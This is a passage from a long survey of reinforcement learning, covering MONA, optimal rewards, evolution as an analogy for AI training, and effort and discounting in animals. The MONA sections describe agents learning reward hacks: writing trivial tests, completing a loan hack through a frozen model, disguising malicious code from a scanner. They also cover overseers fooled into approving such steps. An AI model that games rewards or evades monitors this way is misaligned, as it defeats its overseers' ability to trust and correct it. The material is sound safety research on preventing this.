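A longer horizon also does not always earn more reward. Farquhar and colleagues give an example with two paths of three steps each. The rewards are 1, −10 and 100 on the upper path and −1, 10 and −100 on the lower.

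| Horizon | Upper path | Lower path | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 1 | −1 | upper |
| 2 steps | −9 | 9 | lower |
| 3 steps | 91 | −91 | upper |

The one-step learner is right by luck, and a learner with a short horizon could likewise begin a long hack because the opening steps happen to score well. This is why Farquhar and colleagues could not prove that a given horizon rules out all hacks beyond a given length.

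The short horizon may also have helped only because it kept the agent from discovering the hack. To test this, the researchers trained a neural network that blocked the camera every time, then continued training it with MONA. It unlearned the hack in about as many steps as a new network needed to learn the intended behaviour, so the change in incentives was enough on its own to remove the hack.

### Approval based on what actually happens

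An overseer might want to wait and see how a step turns out before approving it. This would undo the protection. If the approval for a step equals γE[V(s′)], the discounted return that actually follows, the MONA objective becomes

r(s, a) + γE[V(s′)],

which is the objective of ordinary reinforcement learning. In the programming task, an overseer who waited for the final score would approve of trivial tests, because the program passes them all. Short-sighted optimisation makes no difference if the approval already contains the later reward.

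A less direct version also failed. Farquhar and colleagues had a frozen model (one that no longer learned) finish the loan task after each first step, and used the result as the approval. The learner could no longer coordinate with its own future behaviour, but it soon found first steps that led the frozen model to complete the hack.

The overseer should therefore base its approval on a prediction made without observing the outcome. In the most cautious version, the overseer asks whether the step would help if the overseer had to finish the task alone, which excludes any plan the overseer could not carry out. Farquhar and colleagues expect that it will often be better for the overseer to predict how useful the step will be if the agent continues the task. Shah suggests in a comment on the blog post that the overseer of a computer-using agent should also see the immediate result of each action,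 such as the page that opens after a click. This should prevent many simple mistakes and is probably safe.

The problem can return if the overseer relies on predictions, such as those from a prediction market in which traders bet on the agent's final reward. Some traders may notice that a step sets up a hack and correctly bet on a high reward. The overseer sees only the high price and approves the step. In the discussion with Filan, the risk depended on how much the overseer knows. An overseer who does not see that a step will lead to a high reward has no reason to approve it, and one who understands the whole hack will reject it. The danger arises when the overseer can foresee the reward but not how the agent will get it. For example, an agent might set up a company that the overseer rightly expects to be profitable, without realising that the profits will come from fraud.

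Richard Ngo raised a similar objection in 2020, with the example of an agent that writes a book. The overseer reads the first paragraph, imagines the finished book and approves because it seems likely to sell, but doesn't notice that it is turning into propaganda for AI. Lindner accepted that such a policy could be optimal under MONA, but thought training was unlikely to find it, because the model would already have to be planning the later steps. Filan replied with a deliberately unrealistic case that needs no such plan. An agent makes chemicals, one of which makes people slightly light-headed and pleased. If the overseer predicts this pleasure and counts it as a good sign, each small increase in the effect earns more approval. Lindner had no argument that ruled this out. The disagreement is about how often a real overseer would approve a step because of a reward the overseer should distrust.

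### An overseer that has to learn

In the camera experiment, the approval came from a policy that already solved the task properly, but a practical overseer would have to learn what to approve. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) made a first attempt at this in the same grid world. One simple classifier estimated the probability that a step would lead to the intended behaviour, and another estimated the probability that it would lead to hacking. The approval was the difference between the two probabilities.

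| Training | Hacking | Intended behaviour | Training steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5% | 7.7% | about 1,000,000 |
| MONA with ideal approval | 0% | 99.9% | about 1,000,000 |
| MONA with the best learned approval | 0% | 11.9% | 1,536 |

Heath took the first two rows from data the original researchers had released, rather than repeating their runs. The last row comes from a new training run that was less than 1/600 as long. An agent that rarely pushes any box into the hole has little opportunity to push in two, so the absence of hacking may only mean that the agent had hardly learned anything. Heath points out that longer training could lead to better behaviour or renewed hacking. Most of the results also come from single runs.

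The classifiers needed examples of hacking to learn to recognise it. MONA is attractive mainly because the overseer should not have to recognise hacks, so learning approval this way gives up part of that advantage. A learned approval model could instead predict only usefulness, but Heath's results do not show whether that would work.

### Good plans that look bad

MONA also excludes good strategies that the overseer cannot foresee. The standard example is move 37 in the second game that AlphaGo, a Go program, played against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Experts first took the move for a mistake and later recognised it as brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues think MONA would have made such a move difficult or impossible to learn. In Go this would be a loss with no benefit, because the rules define winning exactly. Where the reward only approximates what people want, the overseer may be unable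 to tell whether a high-scoring plan it does not understand is a real discovery or exploits the measure.

The loss may be smaller than this example suggests, because people can often recognise a good idea they would not have had themselves. Filan notes that commentators who saw move 37 found it unusual but did not dismiss it, and that looking ten moves ahead is often enough to explain a surprising opening move. Lindner compares this with research proposals, which are much easier to judge than to invent. Filan suggests training a Go program using a good amateur's evaluations as the approval signal, to measure how far it could surpass its overseer.

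A theorem in the MONA paper shows that if the approval is the value function of an expert's policy, the MONA policy earns at least as much reward as the expert, starting from any state. For example, if the expert's usual action leads to a return of 5, but another action would lead to 7 with the expert acting from then on, the learner takes the other action. An agent that only imitated the expert would earn 5. The theorem assumes perfect optimisation, and its guarantee applies to the reward as the designer wrote it, including any flaws.

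Step size involves a similar trade-off. A longer step gives the agent more room to find good solutions, but also more room for single-step hacks. With a shorter step, an overseer might judge a research agent's approach after an hour instead of its results after a day. Lindner advises using the longest step in which the model could not cause a catastrophe or set up a plan that people could not undo. For a highly capable agent, a safe step might be very short.

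In 2025 Farquhar and colleagues intended MONA for later systems whose hacks people might miss. They did not recommend it for the systems of the time, because they expected that developers could detect most hacks and correct the reward. Training a later system against a monitor can make its hacks harder to detect. For example, if a scanner checks an agent's outgoing code for malicious programs, ordinary training may reward the agent for disguising them. Under MONA, disguised code should earn no more approval than undisguised code, even if the overseer never thought of this trick.

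### Goals from other training

MONA controls the rewards in one stage of training, but a language model has already been through other stages. Ngo also objects that the model may have acquired goals with a longer horizon than its current rewards, and might then choose a single action that commits its later behaviour to those goals. MONA would not reward the action for that reason, but might still reinforce it if it also looked good to the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues consider this a reasonable concern, though not a necessary result of the method. They add that agents that do well under MONA for other reasons might also be the kind that reason this way.

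The overseer's approval might encourage longer-term goals. Carlsmith argues that training a model to pursue long-term goals makes it more likely to develop goals that extend beyond the training episode, even if the episodes are short. MONA's episodes last one step, but its overseer rewards actions for their expected long-term usefulness. A model could learn only to take steps that look useful to the overseer, or it could adopt the distant result as its own goal. Both would earn the same approval as long as they led to the same actions.

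## Reward signals shaped by evolution

In MONA, an overseer that looks ahead sets the reward for a learner that doesn't. Animals also learn from rewards they did not choose, but these come from natural selection, which has no foresight. Natural selection is a slow outer loop that changes the genes behind hunger, pain and pleasure over generations, depending on how many descendants each animal leaves over its whole lifetime. Learning is the fast inner loop, in which those feelings change behaviour within minutes or days.

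Some of these rewards have no obvious link to survival. Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, cite findings that hungry rats sometimes explore unfamiliar places instead of eating, and will cross electrified grids to reach new ones. Children explore so soon after birth that they have had little chance to learn that exploring can lead to food. Singh and colleagues conclude that exploring is rewarding from the start because it helped earlier generations survive and reproduce. An animal that explores instead of eating misses a meal, but knowing its surroundings may benefit it more over its lifetime.

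### The optimal reward problem

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, turned this idea into a search problem. Take a learner A, a set R of reward functions it could have, and a distribution P of environments it might be born into. The learner lives in an environment M, learns from a reward function r and produces a life history h. A fitness function F gives that history a score, such as the number of meals eaten. The optimal reward function is

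r* = arg max (r in R) E[F(h)], where M ~ P and h ~ ⟨A(r), M⟩.

The search tries each reward function in many environments, averages the fitness agents achieve over their lifetimes, and keeps the function with the highest average.

A fitness-based reward function gives the learner reward only for events that raise F. If R includes this function, r* does at least as well, because the search could have picked it. *The Optimal Reward Problem* (Sorg, 2011) applies the same formula to an engineer who judges an agent by one reward function and trains it with another. The learner may also have a shorter horizon than the outer loop. In the simulations below, it typically discounts with γ = 0.99, while a meal late in life adds as much to F as an early one.

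### Thirst, play and exploration

The first experiment used a 6-by-6 grid with food in one corner and water in another. Eating raised the learner's fitness by 1. Drinking did not raise fitness, but a thirsty learner could not eat. After a drink, thirst returned with a probability of 0.1 at each step. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions over lifetimes of 75,000 steps.

The best reward function gave −0.05 to a learner that was hungry and thirsty and −0.01 to one that was only hungry, a penalty of 0.04 for thirst. A fitness-based reward would have treated these states alike. Every reward function that beat the best fitness-based one penalised thirst, but some others rewarded avoiding thirst so much that the learner did not eat often enough. The positions of food and water changed from life to life, so the reward could only penalise thirst, and each learner had to find the water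 itself.

In a second experiment, the grid held two boxes. A closed box normally contained food, but the learner had to open it and eat on the next step, before the food escaped. In one version, the boxes stayed empty for the first half of a 20,000-step life. The best of 54,000 reward functions gave a hungry learner −0.01 when a box was half open and −0.05 otherwise. The learner therefore spent the first half of its life opening empty boxes. When the food arrived, it had already learned to open boxes, while a learner with the best fitness-based reward still had to learn that opening a box led to food.

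The largest difference came from a 3-by-3 grid with three dead-end corridors. A simulated bird looks for a worm at the end of one corridor and cannot see it until it gets there. After each meal, a new worm appears in a different corridor. The bird plans with a model that has no memory of where it has already looked, so it expects food in places where it found food before. Singh and colleagues added an exploration term to its reward,

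1 − 1/c,

where c is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same state. Repeating an action at once earns 0, and repeating it after 100 steps earns 0.99.

| Reward | Worms eaten in 10,000 steps |
|---|---|
| Eating only | 1.1 |
| None, so the bird moves at random | 60.5 |
| Eating (weight 0.147) and exploration (weight 0.989) | 408.7 |

When rewarded only for eating, the bird usually got stuck where its model predicted a worm, and it did worse than a bird moving at random. The reward that led to the most eating weighted exploration almost seven times as heavily as food.

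A better reward only partly made up for the flaw in the model. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, also tested a bird that could remember which corridors it had checked. Over 200,000 steps, it ate 0.115 worms per step, compared with 0.075 for the forgetful bird with the best reward.

### Planners with a short lookahead

In another test, the bird can see the worm but can plan only a fixed number of steps ahead. From the worst starting point, it must look 8 steps ahead to find a plan that ends in a meal. If it can look only 4 steps ahead and the worm is distant, every plan scores 0 under the eating-only reward, so the bird picks a direction at random. The exploration term gives it a reason to leave the corridor and try another, until the worm comes within range.

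Sorg and colleagues searched for the best reward at each lookahead from 0 to 9 steps. With no lookahead, the bird moves at random whatever its reward. With 8 or more steps, the eating-only reward produces the best behaviour. Between these depths, the exploration term helped greatly, in some cases as much as at least two extra steps of lookahead.

Changing the reward can also make the bird take a longer route. In one grid, the short way to the next worm led through a dark room of two squares that the bird's sensor could not tell apart. With the eating-only reward, the bird kept entering the room and leaving on the same side, because its model predicted that it would sometimes come out on the other side, and it ate only 0.014 worms per step. The best reward penalised places where the model was often wrong, so the bird walked around the room and ate 0.0895 worms per step. The best possible policy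 that avoids the room achieves 0.0903.

### A reward that depends on the length of life

The best inner reward can even reverse the designer's preferences. Sorg describes a grid with worms in one corner and fish in another, where a worm is worth 0.04 to the designer and a fish is worth 1. To get a fish, the learner has to carry a worm to the fish without eating it. It therefore gives up a small reward now for one 25 times as large. The learner needed about 12,000 steps to learn this. Sorg looked for the best reward in lives of 1,000 to 50,000 steps:

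| Length of life in steps | Best inner reward | What the learner mostly eats |
|---|---|---|
| Up to about 12,000 | Small reward for worms, none for fish | Worms |
| About 12,000 to 25,000 | High reward for worms, heavy penalty for fish | Worms |
| 26,000 or more | High reward for fish, heavy penalty for worms | Fish |

In a life of 20,000 steps, the learner can learn to fish but has too little time left to make the effort worthwhile, so the best reward discourages fishing. In longer lives, a penalty for eating worms stops the learner from eating its bait on the way to fish. With the designer's reward, the learner takes up fishing only in lives of about 40,000 steps or more.

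### When the true objective is enough

These differences come from the learner's limits. A bird that sees the worm and can plan eight steps ahead needs no exploration term. Sorg and colleagues conjecture that, in general, an agent with no limits would do as well with the true objective as with any other reward.

The economists Samuelson and Swinkels, whom Singh and colleagues quote, concluded that an agent that fully understood the causes and statistics of its world would leave more descendants if it valued only descendants than if it also valued eating and sex, because the extra values would sometimes lead it away from the best action. The extra values can be useful to an agent that lacks this understanding. Sorg reports their example of people who stay afraid of a snake after learning that it is harmless. This fear can protect them because people sometimes misidentify snakes, and someone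 who acts on a mistaken identification may die.

With a longer life, the learner with the boxes could eventually find out from food alone that it should open them. But the forgetful bird rewarded only for eating ate only about two worms in 200,000 steps, so more time did not help it. Potential-based shaping would not help the bird either, because it leaves the best policy under the bird's faulty model unchanged.

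The usual remedy for a planner's short lookahead is to add an estimate of future value at the last step it considers, much like the exit values in the two-room maze. In *Optimal Rewards versus Leaf-Evaluation Heuristics in Planning Agents*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis compared this with changing the reward. Sorg reports that a suitable reward can reproduce the effect of any such estimate, and that changing the reward did better in several kinds of planner. The tests included the board game Othello.

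All these searches compared reward functions directly, using features that the researchers had chosen. *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action* (2024) describes a simulation closer to biology. Agents inherit a parent's reward function with mutations, learn during their lives, and have more children if they keep up their energy. Starting from random rewards, populations could evolve a positive reward for food and a slightly negative one for movement. But the reward for movement sometimes evolved to be strongly positive, even though this can make agents too active and inefficient at finding food.

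### Slow feedback that limits fast feedback

Gwern Branwen's *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* applies the two-level account to companies and pain. The outer loop is slow and learns little from each case, but it measures the result that matters, such as survival or bankruptcy. The inner loop learns quickly from frequent signals that may be biased. The outer loop limits the damage from biased signals by eliminating systems that follow them for too long.

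A company may make billions of decisions, and managers cannot tell from a bankruptcy which of them were wrong, so they rely on faster measures, such as the number of daily users. A company can do well by this measure while losing money, but only until the money runs out. Branwen considers this outer loop of market selection much weaker than biological evolution. Markets select among varied companies, but a successful company cannot copy itself as a bacterium can, so good practices do not build up from one company to the next as useful genes do.

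Pain is an example within one body. Leprosy and diabetes can destroy the sense of pain, and researchers once tried to replace it with gloves and socks that warned of dangerous heat or pressure. The wearers ignored the warnings when stopping was inconvenient. After the researchers added electric shocks, some wearers switched the device off, did something dangerous and switched it back on. Branwen concludes that pain has to be unpleasant and hard to turn off, because people's plans are too unreliable to go unchecked.

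Pain is an immediate signal that restrains a longer-term plan that may be mistaken, whereas the ant's manager corrected a short-sighted worker. People can override pain, as when they accept a vaccination or, in an extreme case, cut off a trapped hand to save their lives. Pain acts within a lifetime, so it belongs to the inner loop in the optimal reward problem. Branwen treats it as an outer check on planning because a person cannot decide to stop feeling it. The check can also be wrong, as in chronic pain that serves no purpose.

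### Carrying out adaptations

Biologists sometimes describe organisms as "adaptation-executers" instead of "fitness-maximizers", a phrase Branwen quotes. Natural selection can only spread inherited tendencies that raised fitness in the past. It cannot adjust an animal's behaviour to its current situation, so the animal acts on those tendencies whether or not they raise its fitness now.

In Sorg's fishing task, a learner given the best reward function for a life of 25,000 steps soon settles into eating worms. If its life lasts 50,000 steps, the same reward function still discourages fishing, although fishing would now earn the designer far more. The learner is doing well by its own reward, which the outer loop chose for a shorter life.

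### Whether AI training resembles evolution

Some arguments about AI risk use evolution as a precedent. Selection for fitness produced people, who can plan far ahead but mostly do not try to have as many descendants as possible. Training an AI system for one objective might likewise produce a system that pursues a different one. A related argument predicts a "sharp left turn", a sudden jump in AI capabilities like the rapid growth of human abilities once culture developed.

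Steven Byrnes, in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, doubts that developers will build artificial general intelligence (AGI) the way evolution built the brain. For the analogy to hold, an automated search would have to do most of the design work and find an algorithm that is intelligent without further help from the search. Byrnes expects people to design the learning algorithm instead. Automated search works best for programs that are complicated but quick to run, such as image classifiers. Learning algorithms rest on fairly simple principles but may take weeks to run, so testing many of them takes a long time.

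Byrnes prefers to compare the genome to the code that engineers write, and a lifetime of learning to the training of a model. In this comparison, engineers take the place of evolution. The problem of differing objectives remains, and Byrnes expects difficult alignment problems either way. An engineer who tries rewards until the agent performs well is solving an optimal reward problem, and the best reward for that agent may not match what the engineer wants.

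One objection to Byrnes is that training already produces inner learners. Branwen gives the example of a network trained in a T-shaped maze where the reward sometimes moves from one arm to the other. The network can learn to remember recent failures and switch arms after a few, with no further change to its parameters. Byrnes accepts that the language model GPT-3 learned in a similar sense while processing a text, but does not think this kind of learning is enough for AGI. Byrnes also thinks research on learning to learn mostly involves adjusting settings in algorithms that people designed.

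*Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (Pope, 2023) argues that the balance between learning within a lifetime and genetic evolution differs from the balance in AI development. If a brain makes two updates per second, it makes about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, while evolution makes one. Without culture, everything an animal has learned dies with it. Even if human culture preserved only 1/10,000 of what each generation learned, it would advance about 100,000 times as fast as genetic evolution. Pope attributes the jump in human abilities to the start of this cultural transmission. AI developers have no comparable gain left to make, because they already use most of their computing power to train one large model instead of millions of short-lived ones.

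Pope also denies that modern people are an example of a trained system that fails in new surroundings, because a person born today learns in the modern world from infancy. Ancestral and modern humans are therefore more like two separate training runs than one model that was trained and then deployed.

A defender of the analogy could accept this and still worry about the reward. Sorg's learner also starts from scratch in each life, but a reward chosen for short lives works poorly in a long one. The best reward can differ from the true objective even without an extreme imbalance between the loops, since Sorg's designer compared the results of each reward directly and still did best with one that differed.

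Some AI training also has an outer loop that changes the inner reward. Branwen describes DeepMind agents that learned to play a capture-the-flag video game from points they earned during matches. Population-based training selected among 30 agents by whether they won, and adjusted their internal rewards. But it could correct the agents after each set of matches, whereas evolution does not intervene during an animal's life. Pope's argument is therefore stronger against expecting a sudden jump in capabilities than against the possibility that an outer loop will select a reward different from its own objective.

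### Learning rules found by search

When Byrnes wrote, people had designed all the well-known learning algorithms, and he knew of no state-of-the-art one found by automated search. Sygkounas, Loutfi and Persson (2026), in *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models*, have since searched directly for new update rules, the part of a learning algorithm that turns experience into changes to the agent. Their method extends an earlier system that used language models to evolve reward functions.

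The search works as follows:

1. A language model writes a set of update rules as computer code.
2. The program uses each rule to train agents from scratch in five environments, with five runs in each. The tasks include balancing a pole, landing a spacecraft and making a simulated cheetah run.
3. It takes the best result from each run, averages these within each environment, puts the averages on a common scale and combines them into one fitness score.
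4. The language model rewrites one part of a successful rule or combines two rules. A new rule replaces a weak one if it scores at least as well as the average of its group.

Sygkounas and colleagues did not let the model use several standard techniques, including value estimates that depend on later value estimates, as in the Bellman equation, because they wanted to encourage new ideas. They ran the search twice with each of two language models, for ten generations. The best rules reached fitness scores of 0.65 to 0.69 with GPT-5.2 and 0.37 to 0.47 with Claude 4.5 Opus. After further tuning of their numerical settings, the discovered algorithms were competitive with four established human-designed algorithms, SAC, PPO, DQN and A2C.

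This search had the same two loops as evolution, since testing one rule took 25 complete training runs. It was slow, at about 30 hours per generation on four A100 processors. The outer score used the best result at any point in training, so a rule could score well even if its agents later got worse. A fitness measure that summed rewards over an agent's whole life would have penalised that decline.

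The result weakens Byrnes's case that people will have to invent learning algorithms themselves. It does less to challenge the doubt that a search will produce an algorithm its programmers cannot understand, because the language models wrote these rules in code that a programmer can read.

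## Animals and people who accept effort now for a later goal

Natural selection gave animals both a liking for food and a reluctance to waste effort, and these conflict when the better meal takes more work. In a standard test, a hungry rat chooses between two arms of a T-shaped maze, one with four food pellets and the other with two. The arm with two is open, but the rat must climb a wire-mesh barrier up to 30 cm high to reach the four. *Dopamine, Effort-Based Choice, and Behavioral Economics* credits Salamone and colleagues with developing this test.

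### Rats that stop climbing

In *The role of rat medial frontal cortex in effort-based decision making* (2002), Walton and colleagues trained rats until they chose to climb the barrier on almost every trial. The researchers then destroyed the medial frontal cortex, a region near the midline at the front of the brain. After surgery, the rats took the two pellets that required no climbing on almost every trial.

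The rats could still climb, and they remembered where the food was. When Walton and colleagues put an identical barrier in each arm, the rats again chose the arm with four pellets. They also chose it when the barrier was lower or the difference in food was larger. The damage had changed how much food it took to make a given climb worthwhile. A later experiment traced the effect to one part of the region, the anterior cingulate cortex (ACC).

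Other laboratories have repeated the result. Holec, Pirot and Euston (2014), in *Not all effort is equal*, used a 35.6 cm ramp and a chocolate drink, with about twelve times as much drink behind the ramp. Nine rats climbed on 85.6% of trials before the researchers damaged the ACC and on 24% afterwards. Eight rats that had sham surgery, which left the brain intact, climbed on 81.9%. Croxson, Walton and colleagues (2014), in *Unilateral medial frontal cortex lesions cause a cognitive decision-making deficit in rats*, found a similar fall in rats with frontal damage on only one side, combined with a loss of dopamine, a chemical messenger involved in learning and motivation. The rate fell from over 75% to under 20% at first, compared with 72.3% in rats that had sham surgery. In a second experiment, one-sided frontal damage alone changed the rats' choices.

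Holec and colleagues also checked their videos to see which arm the rats entered first. In the first ten trials after surgery, rats with ACC damage turned towards the ramp 71% of the time but climbed it only 7% of the time. Rats in the sham group turned towards it 89% of the time and climbed it 83% of the time. Some of the damaged rats put their paws on the ramp and then backed away. Holec and colleagues concluded that the ACC matters more for continuing with an action when it gets hard than for choosing it.

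The effect depends on what the rat must do to get the larger reward. Holec and colleagues found no clear change when rats had to press a weighted lever for it. They also cite experiments that used a delay instead of physical effort, in which ACC damage made no difference but damage to other regions did. ACC damage therefore does not simply lower the rat's discount factor.

### A higher level that reduces the cost of effort

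Holroyd and Yeung (2012) proposed an explanation based on hierarchical reinforcement learning, in which the anterior cingulate cortex (ACC) selects options and keeps the animal working on them until they are finished. Vassena, Holroyd and Alexander (2017) explain in *Computational Models of Anterior Cingulate Cortex* that the proposal was partly a response to conflicting evidence. Brain scans suggested that the ACC controls behaviour from moment to moment, but people with damage there do not show the dramatic problems this would imply.

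Holroyd and McClure turned the proposal into a computational model in *Hierarchical control over effortful behavior by rodent medial frontal cortex* (2015). It has three levels, which *Dorsal anterior cingulate-brainstem ensemble as a reinforcement meta-learner* matches to regions of the rat's brain:

| Level | What it selects | Region | Effect of its control signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest | When and where to do a task | Prelimbic cortex | Makes switching tasks less costly |
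| Middle | The task | Dorsal ACC | Makes effortful actions less costly |
| Lowest | Single actions | Dorsal striatum | None |

In the maze, the middle level might select the task of getting the four pellets. The lowest level counts the effort of each action against it, so it would normally avoid the barrier. The control signal makes effort count less, enough for the rat to finish the task. The signal's strength depends on the background level of dopamine, which the model treats as a measure of the average reward rate. A rat's willingness to work should therefore depend on how rewarding its surroundings have been.

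A made-up example shows how this could explain Walton's results. Suppose that the effort of climbing the barrier reduces the reward's value by three pellets and that the control signal halves this reduction. ACC damage removes the signal.

| Situation | Value of larger reward | Value of smaller reward | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy rat | 4 − 1.5 = 2.5 | 2 | larger |
| Damaged ACC | 4 − 3 = 1 | 2 | smaller |
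| Damaged ACC, barriers in both arms | 4 − 3 = 1 | 2 − 3 = −1 | larger |
| Damaged ACC, barrier half as costly | 4 − 1.5 = 2.5 | 2 | larger |
| Damaged ACC, six pellets behind barrier | 6 − 3 = 3 | 2 | larger |

However, a rat with only one level would make the same choices if the damage doubled the weight it gave to effort, so the choices alone cannot show that there are two levels with different objectives. The behaviour of the rats that turned towards the ramp and then gave up fits a hierarchy better, since they seem to have started a task without the motivation to complete it. But in the model the ACC both selects the task and provides the motivation, so damage should affect both. The early turns may have been a habit from weeks of training.

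Holroyd and McClure's simulations reproduced the effects of brain damage on both physical and mental effort in animals. According to Vassena and colleagues, the model does not directly explain brain scans or recordings from single cells. More recent evidence supports the idea that the ACC helps animals keep working. Vázquez, Maulhardt and colleagues (2024), in *Optogenetic Inhibition of Rat Anterior Cingulate Cortex*, used light to switch it off temporarily during a two-choice task. The rats started fewer trials, made more mistakes and were less able to complete their sessions.

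### Leaving a source of food

Animals also give up immediate reward when they leave one source of food to look for another. In *Hierarchical control over foraging behavior by anterior cingulate cortex*, Alejandro and Holroyd (2024) extend the hierarchy to this problem. They propose that the front of the ACC keeps track of goals such as finding food, while an area farther back oversees subgoals such as harvesting fruit and actions such as grabbing an apple.

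The standard rule for when to leave a food source is the marginal value theorem, which says an animal should go once the source yields less than the average for its surroundings. If other bushes provide an average of 5 berries a minute, a bird should leave a bush that has fallen to 4, even though it gets no berries during the flight. The average lets the bird account for later rewards without predicting each one.

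Alejandro and Holroyd describe an experiment in which people harvested fruit from virtual trees whose yield kept falling. One rule is to leave a tree when its yield drops below the average rate of reward in the environment. This rule was better at predicting when people left than models that learned discounted sums of future rewards. But people and other animals often stay longer than the rule predicts. The rule also works less well if yields can rise again or if the forager doesn't know what is available elsewhere.

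### Rival accounts of the same region

Other theories explain the climbing results without a lower level that has its own objective. Under the expected value of control theory, the ACC computes how much control is worth applying, given the likely reward, the effort and other costs. Shenhav et al. (2016) describe control as a way to get better results than automatic behaviour would produce. A rat with ACC damage might then fail to climb because it can no longer tell that the effort is worthwhile.

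*Adaptive effort investment in cognitive and physical tasks* presents a related model that learns when effort is worthwhile. In the model, the ACC and part of the striatum strengthen the brain activity needed for a task, but this boost takes effort. Suppose an animal would give up one pellet to avoid that effort, and the boost raises its chance of success from 50% to 90%. The boost is then worthwhile for a four-pellet reward, where it adds 1.6 pellets on average, but not for a two-pellet reward, where it adds only 0.8.

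An older theory holds that the ACC detects conflict between possible responses, such as when someone has to name the ink color of the word "red" printed in green. Brain scans often show activity in the region during such tasks. But Vassena and colleagues report that damage to it does not consistently impair the adjustments that should follow a conflict. In other models, the ACC predicts what will happen and responds when the prediction is wrong.

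Foraging studies have not settled whether activity in the anterior cingulate cortex (ACC) reflects the value of leaving or the difficulty of the decision. These are hard to separate because the decision is most difficult when staying and leaving are about equally good. *ACC representations of reward-driven motivation over hierarchically-organized behavior* describes the region's function as still vigorously debated.

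### Preferences that reverse over time

A person can also make inconsistent choices about present and future rewards without having two levels. So far, each step of delay has reduced a reward by the same factor, γ, which is called exponential discounting. People and animals often behave more as if they used hyperbolic discounting, in which value falls quickly at first and then more slowly. For a reward of size A after a delay D, the value is

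V = A/(1 + kD),

where k sets how steeply value falls. With k = 1 and delays in days, a reward of 50 after 1 day is worth 25, while 100 after 5 days is worth 16.7. If both rewards are 10 days further away, the order reverses:

| Delay for 50 | Delay for 100 | Value of 50 | Value of 100 | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 5 days | 25.0 | 16.7 | 50 |
| 3 days | 7 days | 12.5 | 12.5 | either |
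| 11 days | 15 days | 4.2 | 6.3 | 100 |

Someone with these values plans to wait for the 100, but switches to the 50 once it is less than three days away, even though only the time remaining has changed. The first day of delay halves a reward's value, while the eleventh reduces it by only about 8%, so the four extra days matter much more when the rewards are close.

Exponential discounting cannot produce this reversal. Adding 10 days to both delays multiplies both values by γ¹⁰, which leaves their order unchanged. A person always prefers the 100 if their γ is above 0.84 per day, and always prefers the 50 if it is lower.

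### Commitment, planners and doers

A person who expects to change preference can use a commitment device, which makes it harder or impossible to act on the new preference. For example, a savings account can block withdrawals until a set date. In the case above, the person could agree to pay a fee for taking the 50. One day before the 50 arrives, it is worth 8.3 more than the 100, so a fee of 10 charged at that point would be enough to keep the person waiting for the 100. The person has to make the agreement while still preferring the 100.

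Richard Thaler and Hersh Shefrin's *An Economic Theory of Self-Control* (1981) instead compares a person to an organisation with a planner and a series of doers. The planner cares about the person's whole lifetime, but each doer cares only about the present period. The planner can restrict the doers' choices, as the blocked savings account does. It can also change their incentives, for example by making overspending feel bad, which works like a pseudo-reward.

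The planner-doer account describes a conflict between two levels, like the one between the manager and a short-sighted worker. In the hyperbolic account, a person has a single valuation that ranks the rewards differently on different days, so when the 50 is a day away, no part of the person still prefers the 100. In the planner-doer account, the planner prefers the 100 throughout, even if the doer takes the 50. Both accounts can explain why people use commitment devices, so their use does not show which account is right.

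### Many discount factors in one brain

A preference reversal can also come from averaging several exponential discounters, as Kurth-Nelson and Redish (2009), in *Temporal-Difference Reinforcement Learning with Distributed Representations*, proposed. Their model agent contains many small agents, each with its own γ. The effect appears even with just two:

| | 50 after 1 day | 100 after 5 days | 50 after 11 days | 100 after 15 days |
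|---|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.5 | 25.0 | 3.1 | 0.02 | 0.003 |
| γ = 0.9 | 45.0 | 59.0 | 15.7 | 20.6 |
| Average | 35.0 | 31.1 | 7.9 | 10.3 |

The first discounter always prefers the 50 and the second always prefers the 100, but their average switches. At long delays, the impatient discounter gives both rewards almost no value, so the patient one determines the result. If the values of γ are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average weight for a delay of D is

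∫₀¹ γᴰ dγ = 1/(1 + D),

which is exactly the hyperbolic formula with k = 1.

Masset, Tano and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-timescale reinforcement learning in the brain*, found evidence of such a mixture in mice. They recorded dopamine neurons, which are thought to signal reward prediction errors. A prediction error is the reward plus γ times the value of the next state, minus the value previously expected. When a cue announces a reward, the size of a neuron's response should therefore show how much that neuron discounts the delay.

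In the main task, one of four smells told a mouse that water would arrive after 0.6, 1.5, 3.75 or 9.375 seconds. The researchers analysed 50 neurons from the ventral tegmental area, a region deep in the brain. Some responded strongly only to the smell for the shortest delay, while the responses of others fell gradually as the delay grew. The neurons' discount factors averaged 0.56 per second, with a standard deviation of 0.21. At 0.56, water 3.75 seconds away has a weight of 11%. The weight is 38% at one standard deviation above the average and 2% at one below.

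Exponential discounting fitted the single neurons better than hyperbolic discounting. An animal's hyperbolic choices could therefore come from a mixture of neurons that each discount exponentially. In a second task, mice moved along a virtual track towards water, and 90 neurons had an average discount factor of 0.42. The researchers recorded 43 neurons in both tasks, and their discount factors in the two tasks had a correlation of 0.45. A neuron's time horizon thus seems to be partly a lasting property of the cell.

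Several discount factors can help an agent distinguish a small reward soon from a large one later. At γ = 0.5, a reward of 50 after one step and a reward of 100 after two are both worth 25. At γ = 0.9, they are worth 45 and 81, so an agent that uses both discount factors can tell which reward to expect. Masset and colleagues used the neurons' combined responses to estimate when the water would arrive.

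These results do not show that a mouse has competing patient and impatient controllers. All the neurons responded to the same kind of reward, and their discount factors did not correlate with how the mice licked while waiting. A model in which the neurons share one value function fitted the data from the virtual track about as well as a model in which each neuron has its own. The delays also lasted seconds, while a person who saves for retirement waits for decades.

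Differences in time horizon between brain regions relate more closely to a hierarchy. *Dopamine transients follow a striatal gradient of reward time horizons* reports that, in rats, dopamine signals have the longest horizon in the ventral striatum, a shorter one in the dorsomedial striatum and the shortest in the dorsolateral striatum. *Topographic distinction in long-term value signals* describes two dopamine neurons from different parts of the monkey midbrain. One fitted a discount factor of 0.66 and the other fitted 0, the value for a myopic learner.

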